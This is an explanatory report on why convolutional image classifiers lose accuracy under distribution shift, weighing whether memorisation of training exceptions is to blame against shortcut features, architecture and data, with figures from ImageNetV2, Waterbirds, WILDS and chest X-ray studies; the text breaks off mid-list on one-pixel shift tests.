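# Why convolutional networks fail under distribution shift, and whether memorisation in training is to blame

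## What convolutional networks, distribution shift and memorisation are

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small filters at every position of an image and combines the results over many layers, usually to give the image a label such as "cow" or "tumour". Such networks often score well on test images that resemble their training images, and much worse on images that differ in background, style, quality or origin. Researchers call this difference between training and test data a distribution shift, because the two sets come from different distributions (roughly, different sources or mixes of images).

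Researchers disagree about why accuracy drops. One explanation is that a network can reach almost zero error on its training images by combining a crude rule with memorised exceptions, after which training hardly changes it, so it may never learn the properties that would carry over to new images. Judging this explanation requires specifying what "memorisation" means, since the word has at least three meanings in this literature and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

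### Filters, shared weights and pooling

An image of 5 × 5 pixels might have the values 0 0 1 1 1 in every row, so that it is dark on the left and bright on the right. A 2 × 2 filter might have weights of −1 in its left column and +1 in its right column. At each position, the network multiplies the four pixels under the filter by the four weights and adds up the products. On a uniform patch, the products cancel to 0. Where the left column covers dark pixels and the right column covers bright ones, the sum is 2. Sliding the filter over all 16 positions gives a 4 × 4 grid, called a feature map, with the values 0 2 0 0 in every row. This filter detects vertical edges from dark to bright, and the map shows where they are.

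The convolutional layer uses the same four weights at all 16 positions, which is called weight sharing. A layer with a separate weight between each of the 25 pixels and each of the 16 outputs would need 400 weights, and it would have to learn to detect edges separately at each position.

Pooling then shrinks the map. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each 2 × 2 window, so the four rows of 0 2 0 0 become two rows of 2 0. Now move the edge one pixel to the left, so that the image rows read 0 1 1 1 1. The map rows change to 2 0 0 0, but the pooled rows still read 2 0. The network has lost the exact position of the edge and gained some tolerance to small displacements. (Only some: move the edge one pixel to the right instead and the pooled rows become 0 2.)

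Training sets the filters' weights, so nobody has to design them by hand. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) describes a small but typical network for CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. The network has six convolutional layers in three blocks, with 128, 256 and then 512 filters per layer, each covering 3 × 3 positions. Each block ends with 2 × 2 max pooling, so after three blocks each of the last 512 filters has a 4 × 4 map. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, and a linear classifier turns the 512 means into ten scores, one per class. Later filters operate on earlier filters' maps, so they can respond to combinations of edges and colours and, in deeper layers, perhaps to a horn or a hoof.

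However, these operations don't separate the animal from its background. A filter that responds to grass feeds into the final averages in the same way as one that responds to horns, and grass usually covers more of the picture.

### What training minimises

The network converts its class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), then looks for the weights $w$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

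$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, and $p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$ the probability that the network assigns to that label. This loss is the cross-entropy, and in practice training usually adds a mild penalty on large weights. The loss on an example is 0.69 when the network gives the correct label probability 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9, and 0.01 at 0.99. Training adjusts the weights along the slope of this loss. The slope with respect to the score of the correct class has size $1 - p$, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.01 over the same three probabilities. An image that the network already classifies correctly with confidence therefore has little further influence on the weights, however the network came to classify it.

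A low average loss on the training images is a good reason to expect a low loss on new images if both sets are independent samples from one distribution. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that most machine learning algorithms depend on this assumption. Researchers commonly make it true by shuffling their data, but data outside the laboratory isn't shuffled. Their example is the handwritten digits of MNIST. The original NIST data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled it so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. This makes the two distributions similar, but it also removes the information about which properties stay the same from one writer to the next.

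### Three kinds of shift

The most visible kind of shift changes how images look but not what they show. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 object classes. The corruptions fall into four categories: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. A person still recognises a toucan when artificial fog is added to its photograph.

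A shift can also change how common different sorts of image are. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, describe the training data as a mixture of domains:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$$

Each domain $d$ has a distribution $P_d$ and a weight $q_d$, which is its share of the mixture. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, and only the weights change. For example, researchers use CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, to train classifiers of hair colour. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 (under 1%) show blond men. If many of a classifier's users were blond men, the weight of that domain would rise, but no new domain would appear.

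Finally, the test images may come from a domain that was absent from training. Koh and colleagues use the term "domain generalisation" for the task of handling this shift. The new domain may be a different style of image. For example, *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) lists a set of sketch-like images for the ImageNet classes as a domain-shift benchmark, alongside the corruption benchmarks. The new domain may also be a different place. In the Camelyon17 dataset, the task is to find tumours in tissue slides, and the test slides come from a hospital that contributed no training slides and has its own way of staining and collecting samples. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that networks trained by ERM scored 95.2% on slides from the training hospitals and 78.3% on slides from the new one.

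These kinds of shift can overlap. Koh and colleagues mention domains that appear in training, but only very rarely, and one of their datasets, of satellite images, combines new years with changed proportions of regions. It is still useful to distinguish the kinds, because an explanation of one need not explain the others. Blur, for example, degrades the pixels that any rule, good or bad, has to rely on, but it doesn't make unusual backgrounds more common. Koh and colleagues also note that a model can be robust to image corruptions without being robust to shifts between datasets.

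### Cows, camels and the worst group

In the standard illustration, from Arjovsky and colleagues, a convolutional network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pastures, and most of the camel pictures show deserts. The network fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it minimised its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

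This is a thought experiment, and its inventors present it as one, but later papers sometimes retell it as a real result. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, says that Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained a network on cows and camels in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). Their only test with cows was to give three photographs to a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but for two cows by the sea its top five labels included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". The example illustrates a real failure of this kind, but three photographs are too few to measure it.

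In the example, the animal's shape is a core feature, meaning that it predicts the label both in training and after the shift. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but not after the shift. A rule that relies on a spurious feature is a shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) adds example-specific features, which are details that occur in only one training image, such as a particular arrangement of pebbles or a pattern of sensor noise. In this report, "structure" means core features and the relations between them.

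Label and background together define four groups. Cows on grass and camels on sand agree with the spurious correlation and form the majority groups; cows on sand and camels on grass contradict it and form the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the network handles worst. Suppose that a network meets 1,000 test images in the same proportions as in training, with these results:

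| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 460 | 455 | 98.9% |
| Camels on sand | 460 | 455 | 98.9% |
| Camels on grass | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Cows on sand | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Average accuracy is 95%, and accuracy on the worst group is 40%. If the four groups became equally common, the average would fall to about 74% with the same network, and on images from a beach with cows and no camels it would be 40%.

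Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard network by ERM to classify hair colour in CelebA. The network classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, but its test accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. They also built Waterbirds, a version of the cow and camel problem, by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

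Waterbirds also shows how much average accuracy depends on the mix of groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that one ERM network had a test accuracy of 99.7% for landbirds on land, 93.6% for waterbirds on water, 77.8% for landbirds on water and 57.3% for waterbirds on land. These figures come from a single training run, so the exact values deserve little weight. Overall accuracy was 85.8% on the test set, which has a larger share of the rare combinations than the training set. Weighting the same four figures by the group sizes in the training set gives 97.0%.

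### Three senses of memorisation

In its loosest sense, memorisation is the ability to fit arbitrary labels. Convolutional networks can fit training images with randomly assigned labels, while their accuracy on unseen images stays near chance, as in the experiments of *Memorization in image classification* (2026). This shows that a network has the capacity to fit every image of a cow on sand individually, but not whether it does so when the labels are correct and it could learn a more general pattern instead.

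A narrower sense concerns single examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation score of training example $i$ as a difference of two probabilities:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in training set}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

where $h$ is the trained network and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. Say that 95 of 100 networks label a certain cow on sand correctly when it is in their training set, and that 30 of 100 do so when it is left out. Its score is 0.65. An ordinary cow on grass might get 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed constant such as 0.5. A high score is not a fault in itself, and he argues that it can help accuracy when the data contain many rare subtypes.

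In the last sense, a network memorises an image when it relies on example-specific features to classify it correctly. The argument about lost structure depends on this sense, and neither of the other two guarantees it. Suppose the training set contains one photograph of a long-haired Highland cow. Networks may well misclassify the photograph when it is left out of training and classify it correctly when it is included, which gives it a high score. Yet they may do so by learning what long-haired cattle look like, which is a core feature and would help with the next Highland cow. Conversely, a network might respond to an accidental detail in a picture that it would have classified correctly without training on it, and the score would stay near zero.

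Some definitions of memorisation presuppose an answer to whether it is to blame. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes memorisation as the most extreme case of overfitting, where the network learns no generalisable features at all. Under that definition, a network that memorises has failed to learn structure. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, defines memorisation as finding patterns unrelated to the label concept, which he associates with the background of the image. A grass detector could then count as memorisation, even though thousands of training images share the grass. In this report, a grass detector counts as a shortcut, and memorisation covers only what depends on having seen the particular example.

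### The argument and its rivals

The argument, which Bayat and colleagues state most fully, has four steps. The numbers below assume 1,000 training images in the proportions of the table above.

1. A shortcut fits the majority. The background is easy to learn, and a rule based on it classifies 920 of the 1,000 images correctly. Once the network gives those images probability 0.99, each of them costs only 0.01.
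2. Memorisation fits the exceptions. If the rule leaves the 80 exceptions with probability 0.01 for their correct labels, each costs 4.6, and together they account for about 97% of the remaining loss. The network brings this down by using details of the individual pictures.
3. The loss then gives almost no further push towards core features. With every image at 0.99, the average loss is 0.01, and the slope for each image is about a hundredth of its maximum. The animal's shape would still be a better rule, but adopting it would lower the training loss by next to nothing.
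4. The correlation changes. New cows on sand have new pebbles and new noise, so what the network memorised does not apply to them. Only the shortcut is left, and it gives the wrong answer.

The second step is the weak point, because it doesn't explain why a network would fit 80 exceptions one by one when a single rule about shape would fit them and the other 920 images. Bayat and colleagues answer that it depends on which features the network learns fastest. In their mathematical model, the network learns the core feature slowly and relies instead on the shortcut combined with accidental details of individual examples. When there are no such details to use, the network does eventually rely on the core feature. Their central claim is therefore that spurious correlations do not always lead to poor generalisation by themselves, and that the harm comes from combining them with memorisation.

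Li and colleagues give a similar account, but in theirs the push towards core features already weakens at the first step, before the network overfits to the minority. They attribute this to the majority images, which also show cows and camels but stop contributing to that push once the network has fitted them using the shortcut. If this is right, some of the damage precedes memorisation, and preventing memorisation would repair only part of it.

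The argument has a strong and a weak version, which differ on what the network lacks. In the strong version, the network never learns structure, so no layer contains usable information about the shape of a cow. In the weak version, the inner layers do contain that information, but the final classifier gives most of its weight to the background. Bayat and colleagues come close to the strong version when they write that memorisation leaves no incentive to learn generalisable patterns. If the weak version is right, keeping the inner layers and retraining only the last one on balanced data should raise worst-group accuracy. Under the strong version, the inner layers would contain no information about shape for the retrained layer to use.

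Evidence that a network has memorised does not settle which version is true. Chaibub Neto found that small networks, including convolutional ones, learned and memorised at the same time when he trained them to tell pullovers from coats. The task contained no planted shortcut, so the result shows only that memorisation does not imply that a network learned nothing. The Waterbirds networks of Sagawa and colleagues and of Kumar were pretrained on ImageNet, and anything they had learned about the shapes of birds may well come from that pretraining. Such experiments can show that a network fails to use structure, but they are a poor test of whether ERM on the biased data alone would have produced that structure.

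Three rival explanations do without some or all of this argument, and they need not exclude one another or it:

- Architecture: small filters and pooling may favour local texture and colour over the arrangement of parts, whatever the training loss does.
- Training data: the images may simply lack the variation that a network would need, as when *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) raised accuracy on colour-inverted MNIST digits from 29.1% to 99.8% by adding letters from another dataset, in both original and inverted form, to the training set.
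- Shortcuts that need no memorisation: cross-entropy training may prefer an easy spurious feature even when the network fits no exceptions individually.

Sagawa and colleagues retrained their CelebA network by ERM with a penalty on large weights strong enough to keep it from fitting the exceptions, so its worst-group accuracy was only 40.4% on the training images. On test images it was 37.8%, slightly below the 41.1% of the network that had fitted nearly all the training images.

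## Accuracy on new test sets and in real use

CelebA and Waterbirds each contain a spurious feature that researchers knew about in advance. For most image collections, nobody has identified the spurious features, so researchers usually study distribution shift by testing a trained network on images from another source and counting the errors. This measures the size of the failure well but is a poor way to find the cause, because the same fall in accuracy could come from a shortcut, memorisation or harder images.

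### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The mildest shift is a new test set built the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built one for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points. They did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had been tuning networks on the same two test sets for almost a decade, so the published accuracies might have reflected choices that happened to suit those images.

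For CIFAR-10, the group built a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, by drawing 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 came. They matched the mix of search keywords within each class, and two authors labelled the images by the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected candidate images uploaded to the photo site Flickr in about the same period as the originals. They showed these in grids of 48 to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who selected the images that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The group then built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 images, by picking ten per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

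Every model was less accurate on the new images. On ImageNet, ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network of the same family fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, and the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. Older methods that don't use convolutional networks fell by similar amounts (12.5 points for one on CIFAR-10 and 11.0 for one on ImageNet), which is some evidence against blaming this drop on convolution.

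Recht and colleagues considered three causes for the drop in accuracy. Random sampling is too small an effect to explain it, since with 10,000 images it moves accuracy by only about one point either way. The newest models' advantage over older ones grew on the new images, whereas tuning on the old test set should have made it shrink, because the newest models came after the most rounds of tuning and would have benefited most. The group admits that this check would miss tuning that inflated every model's score equally. They concluded that the new images probably come from a slightly different, harder distribution, despite their efforts to copy the old one.

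Researchers who tune networks on a test set are overfitting to it, which is separate from a network memorising its training images. The networks had trained on neither the old test set nor the new one, so memorised details should be about equally useless on both, unless either contains near-copies of training images. Memorisation could therefore explain the drop in accuracy only indirectly, by leaving the network with a shortcut that happens to work better on the old images.

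### How much of the ImageNet drop is real

The drop depends heavily on which correctly labelled photographs go into the test set. Recht and colleagues built two more versions from the same Flickr candidates, using images that a larger share of workers had selected. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the matched set, where the mean selection frequency was 0.73, and by 3.2 points on a set with a mean of 0.85. It rose by 2.1 points on a set with a mean of 0.93.

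Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching was biased. In their analogy, the coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. If we flip every coin ten times and keep only the coins from pile B that land heads every time, their results match pile A's, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

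Selection frequencies from ten workers are noisy in the same way. ImageNet's images had already passed a selection for quality, and the Flickr candidates hadn't, so a high score for a candidate was more often luck. In a simple model of the process, the selection frequencies in the new test set follow a mixture:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

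Here $n$ is the number of workers per image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the spread of selection frequencies among the candidates. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the new set is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the raw candidates when ten workers see each image, and 91% like ImageNet when 40 do.

The real data match the model's predictions. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. They also showed each image to 40 new workers. The original group had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNetV2, but the new workers gave 85.2% and 80.7%, so ImageNetV2 was the harder set. They then reweighted ImageNetV2 to match ImageNet on these better measurements, which cut the drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Correcting for the noise that remains with 40 workers reduced it further,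 to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

About 70% of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 comes from images that people were also less sure about. ImageNetV2 contains more of these images than its makers intended, but that doesn't mean networks classify them accurately. The correction doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10.1, whose makers didn't match selection frequencies. In a small test on that dataset, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for the models as on the original ones.

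### Corruptions, renditions and odd poses

Other test sets depart from ImageNet on purpose, and the drops are much larger. ImageNet-C is the set of 15 corruptions at five severities that the previous section described. Because some corruptions do more damage than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich scaled a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. For corruption $c$, with error rate $E_{s,c}$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

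$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, scored 76.7%. On clean images, it made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so corruption cost it a good part of its lead.

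A second score, the relative mCE, subtracts the clean error from both the numerator and the denominator, so it compares how much accuracy each network loses on corrupted images. ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded in 2019 that years of better architectures had raised accuracy on corrupted images mostly by raising accuracy in general. Their largest networks were an exception. ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%. They also found that when they rescaled a photograph gradually over a series of frames, an 18-layer ResNet's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

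ImageNet-R tests how well networks handle a change of style. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced this set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's creators had told their annotators to leave such pictures out. A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Renditions keep an object's rough shape but change its texture, so this result is relevant to the dispute over texture and shape in the next section.

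For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had workers photograph objects in their own homes. Random instructions specified the background, object rotation and camera viewpoint, so that none of these could indicate the class. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet, and no training set. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on the same classes in ImageNet. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes the group's estimates that performance depended 15% on background, 20% on rotation and 15% on viewpoint.

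Background is the spurious feature in the cow and camel example, but on these figures it accounts for only some of the errors. A chair lying on its side may simply be a view that the training set lacked, with no misleading cue like the sand behind a cow. That fits the rival explanation from training data at least as well as the argument about memorised exceptions.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that ObjectNet scenes contain several objects, whereas most ImageNet photographs show one. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 images and gave the networks only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points over his own scores on whole images, and from 27% to 70% for bananas. The published ObjectNet scores were higher than his whole-image scores, and the gain over them was 10 to 15 points, which still left accuracy well below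 that on ImageNet. Some of the gain may come from removing misleading backgrounds, but cropping also removes competing objects and makes the target larger. Borji added that many ObjectNet images are hard even for people.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022, Yu and colleagues reported 96.5% on ImageNet-R and 82.7% on ObjectNet for CoCa, a model pretrained on billions of labelled and captioned images. But CoCa isn't a convolutional network, and it isn't clear that the renditions in ImageNet-R were a new distribution for it. Hendrycks and colleagues had already raised this doubt about a network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures, because Instagram, unlike ImageNet, contains many renditions.

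### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new test set against its accuracy on the old one, the points lay close to a straight line. With both accuracies in per cent, the fitted lines were

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

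Taori and colleagues (2020) extended this kind of comparison to 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. As Borji summarises their results, a model may do better under shift simply because it is more accurate in general, so a measure of robustness has to control for ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness does this. It is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

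$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - (a \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} + b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from a fit to standard models. For ResNet-152, the ImageNet line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%. The measured accuracy was 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points. The same calculation for four of the networks gives:

| Model | Original ImageNet | Predicted on ImageNetV2 | Measured | Effective robustness |
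|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 62.2% | 61.9% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% | +0.3 |
| PNASNet (best model) | 82.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% | +0.4 |

PNASNet beat ResNet-152 by 5.2 points on the new images, but the line predicted a gap of 5.1 points, so almost none of the difference suggests a gain in robustness. AlexNet's +1.5 relative to the line probably reflects a slight curve in the data, since Recht and colleagues got a better fit on a different scale. After correcting for the bias in ImageNetV2, Engstrom and colleagues still found a linear pattern, with a slope of 1.01 instead of 1.13.

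Why should there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each network $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are themselves normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the network's accuracy on that set is

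$$\text{acc}_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides (the "probit" scale) leaves an expression that is linear in $s_j$. Two test sets give two such expressions for the same skill, and eliminating $s_j$ leaves a straight line from one accuracy to the other:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

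Suppose that both standard deviations are 1 and that the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. The accuracy of a network with skill 1 falls from 76.0% to 63.8%, a loss of 12.2 points, while that of a network with skill 2 falls from 92.1% to 85.6%, a loss of 6.5 points. The better network loses less without any special robustness, which is why the lines on the ordinary scale can have slopes above 1.

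The model assumes that the same images are hard for every network. The convolutional networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment shared many of their errors, which is some evidence for this. But networks could share errors because some pictures are blurry, or because they all learned the same shortcut. Both explanations are compatible with a linear relationship between accuracy on the original and new test sets.

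Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern for satellite images and camera-trap photographs, and across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. Training length matters here because a network that stops training early has presumably memorised fewer of the exceptions in its training data. If memorisation did damage beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy, one might expect early-stopped networks to lie above the line, but on these datasets they mostly don't. This evidence is indirect, since Miller and colleagues didn't measure memorisation and shorter training also changes other things.

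### Where the line breaks

ImageNet-R provides a clear exception. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images distorted in varied ways by two methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. Its error on ordinary photographs was 8.0%, compared with 7.9% for the plain network, but its error on renditions was 53.2% instead of 63.9%. Any line based only on ordinary accuracy would predict nearly the same result for both networks, so the extra training data added about 10 points of effective robustness.

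The same experiments show why the raw gap between two accuracies is a bad measure. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small pixel changes chosen to fool it, had the smallest gap of all the methods, at 43.5 points compared with 56.0 for the plain network. But its error rates, 25.1% on photographs and 68.6% on renditions, were both higher than the plain network's. Recht and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network lay almost exactly on the line for CIFAR-10.1.

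Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise, only weakly predicts robustness to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues partly dispute this. They found that training on synthetic distortions helped with renditions, which are natural images, and that performance on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs tracked performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blur. They agree that the benefit depends on the shift, and no method they tried helped with every one.

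The relationship can also weaken or reverse. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the tumour slides of Camelyon17. Teney and colleagues (2022) trained many classifiers that relied on different features of the same slides. Classifiers that were more accurate at the training hospitals were sometimes less accurate at the new one. They suggest that earlier studies missed such cases because standard training had led all the models compared to rely on much the same features.

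The cow and camel problem shows how this can happen. In the earlier mix of images, the background agrees with the label 92% of the time. A network that uses only the animal's shape, and is right 85% of the time on any background, scores 85% on ordinary test images and 85% on cows on a beach. A network that uses only the background scores 92% and 0%. One that follows the background on a random half of the images and the shape on the other half scores 88.5% and 42.5%. If beach accuracy is plotted against ordinary accuracy, the three networks lie on a straight line that slopes steeply down. ERM rewards accuracy on the training mix, so it favours the network that uses only the background, which does worst on the beach images.

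None of these networks needs to memorise a single image for the line to slope down. A choice between features is enough.

### New streets, cameras and hospitals

Test sets such as ImageNet-R differ from the training images in ways their makers chose, but in real use the differences depend on where the pictures are taken. Hendrycks and colleagues studied this by training networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts. The 200,000 training images were all taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with one camera system. Each test set changed one of these conditions. Earlier years and an older camera made little difference, but in France the error rate roughly doubled, and none of the data augmentation methods they tried helped much. French shopfronts have visibly different architecture and design, and distorting the texture of the training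 images doesn't reproduce those differences.

Camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically, isolate the effect of place even better, because each camera keeps photographing the same background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, the source of the three cow photographs in the previous section, Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures from some cameras, then tested it on new pictures from those cameras and on pictures from cameras it had never seen. It misclassified about 19% of the pictures from familiar cameras and about 41% of those from new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to about 8% and 20%. Removing most of the background therefore helped with both sets of cameras, as it did for Borji, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites.

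WILDS includes a larger version of this task, with 182 classes and 323 cameras. Standard training gave an accuracy of 75.7% at familiar cameras and 71.6% at new ones. Koh and colleagues also report a larger drop, from 47.0 to 31.0, in macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms into a score for each species and gives every species equal weight. At new sites, the network still did well on common animals and empty frames but did much worse on rare species. One would expect this pattern if the network had learned the rare species partly from accidental details of a few pictures, but also if a few pictures, all from one or two sites, were too few to learn anything else from.

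A new site may also be inherently harder, for example because its camera is badly placed or its animals pass at night. Koh and colleagues discuss controlling for this by training a second network with some images from the new site and comparing the two networks on the same test images. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of an accuracy drop comes from the network's failure to generalise and how much from the difficulty of the site.

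In hospitals, the background is subtler. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three institutions: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse at an outside institution than on new X-rays from the institutions where they had trained. A network that trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two and 0.815 in Indiana. (The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing.)

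Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the NIH ones, so the hospital an image came from was a good predictor of the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. They then subsampled the training data to vary how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. When pneumonia was equally common at both sites, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one site as at the other, accuracy rose on new images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

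DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a more extreme case in detectors of COVID-19. Researchers had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, so a detector could predict the label from any trace of the source. The detectors seemed nearly perfect on new images from the same sources but did far worse on images from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues examined which pixels influenced the predictions and found that the detectors relied partly on the edges of the image and on the letters that mark a patient's left or right side.

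The pneumonia experiment comes closest to identifying a cause, because it changes the strength of one spurious feature and keeps the rest of the training set similar. It identifies a shortcut, which a network can exploit without memorising any patients. The study doesn't show whether these networks also memorised the patients who contradicted the shortcut, such as the few NIH patients with pneumonia, or whether they would have learned more about lungs if they couldn't memorise those patients.

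To find that out, researchers would have to keep the shortcut at a fixed strength, vary how much the network memorises, and compare accuracy at the outside hospital. Measuring how a network's internals change as accuracy falls can't replace that experiment. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the mix of filters behind a prediction drifts further from its training average as the gap between training and test performance grows, with correlations mostly above 0.8. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* reports that a ResNet-50 separates classes about a third as strongly on ImageNet-R as on ImageNet. Both changes could accompany a drop from any of the causes discussed so far, including test images that are simply harder.

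## Tests with altered images

Images from a new hospital or camera differ from the training images in many properties at once. Researchers can narrow down the cause of a network's errors by altering one property, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the network's answer changes.

### Shifts of one pixel

Moving the picture by one pixel is about the smallest alteration possible. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tried this on 1,000 random ImageNet images with six networks that other people had already trained. They used four procedures:

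- Crop a random square from the photograph, resize it to the 224 × 224 pixels that most of these networks expect, then crop again one pixel further along the diagonal.
- Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, paste it at a random place on a black background, then move it by one pixel.
- Do the same, but fill the background with colours blended from the edge of the photograph.
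- Leave the small photograph where it is and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

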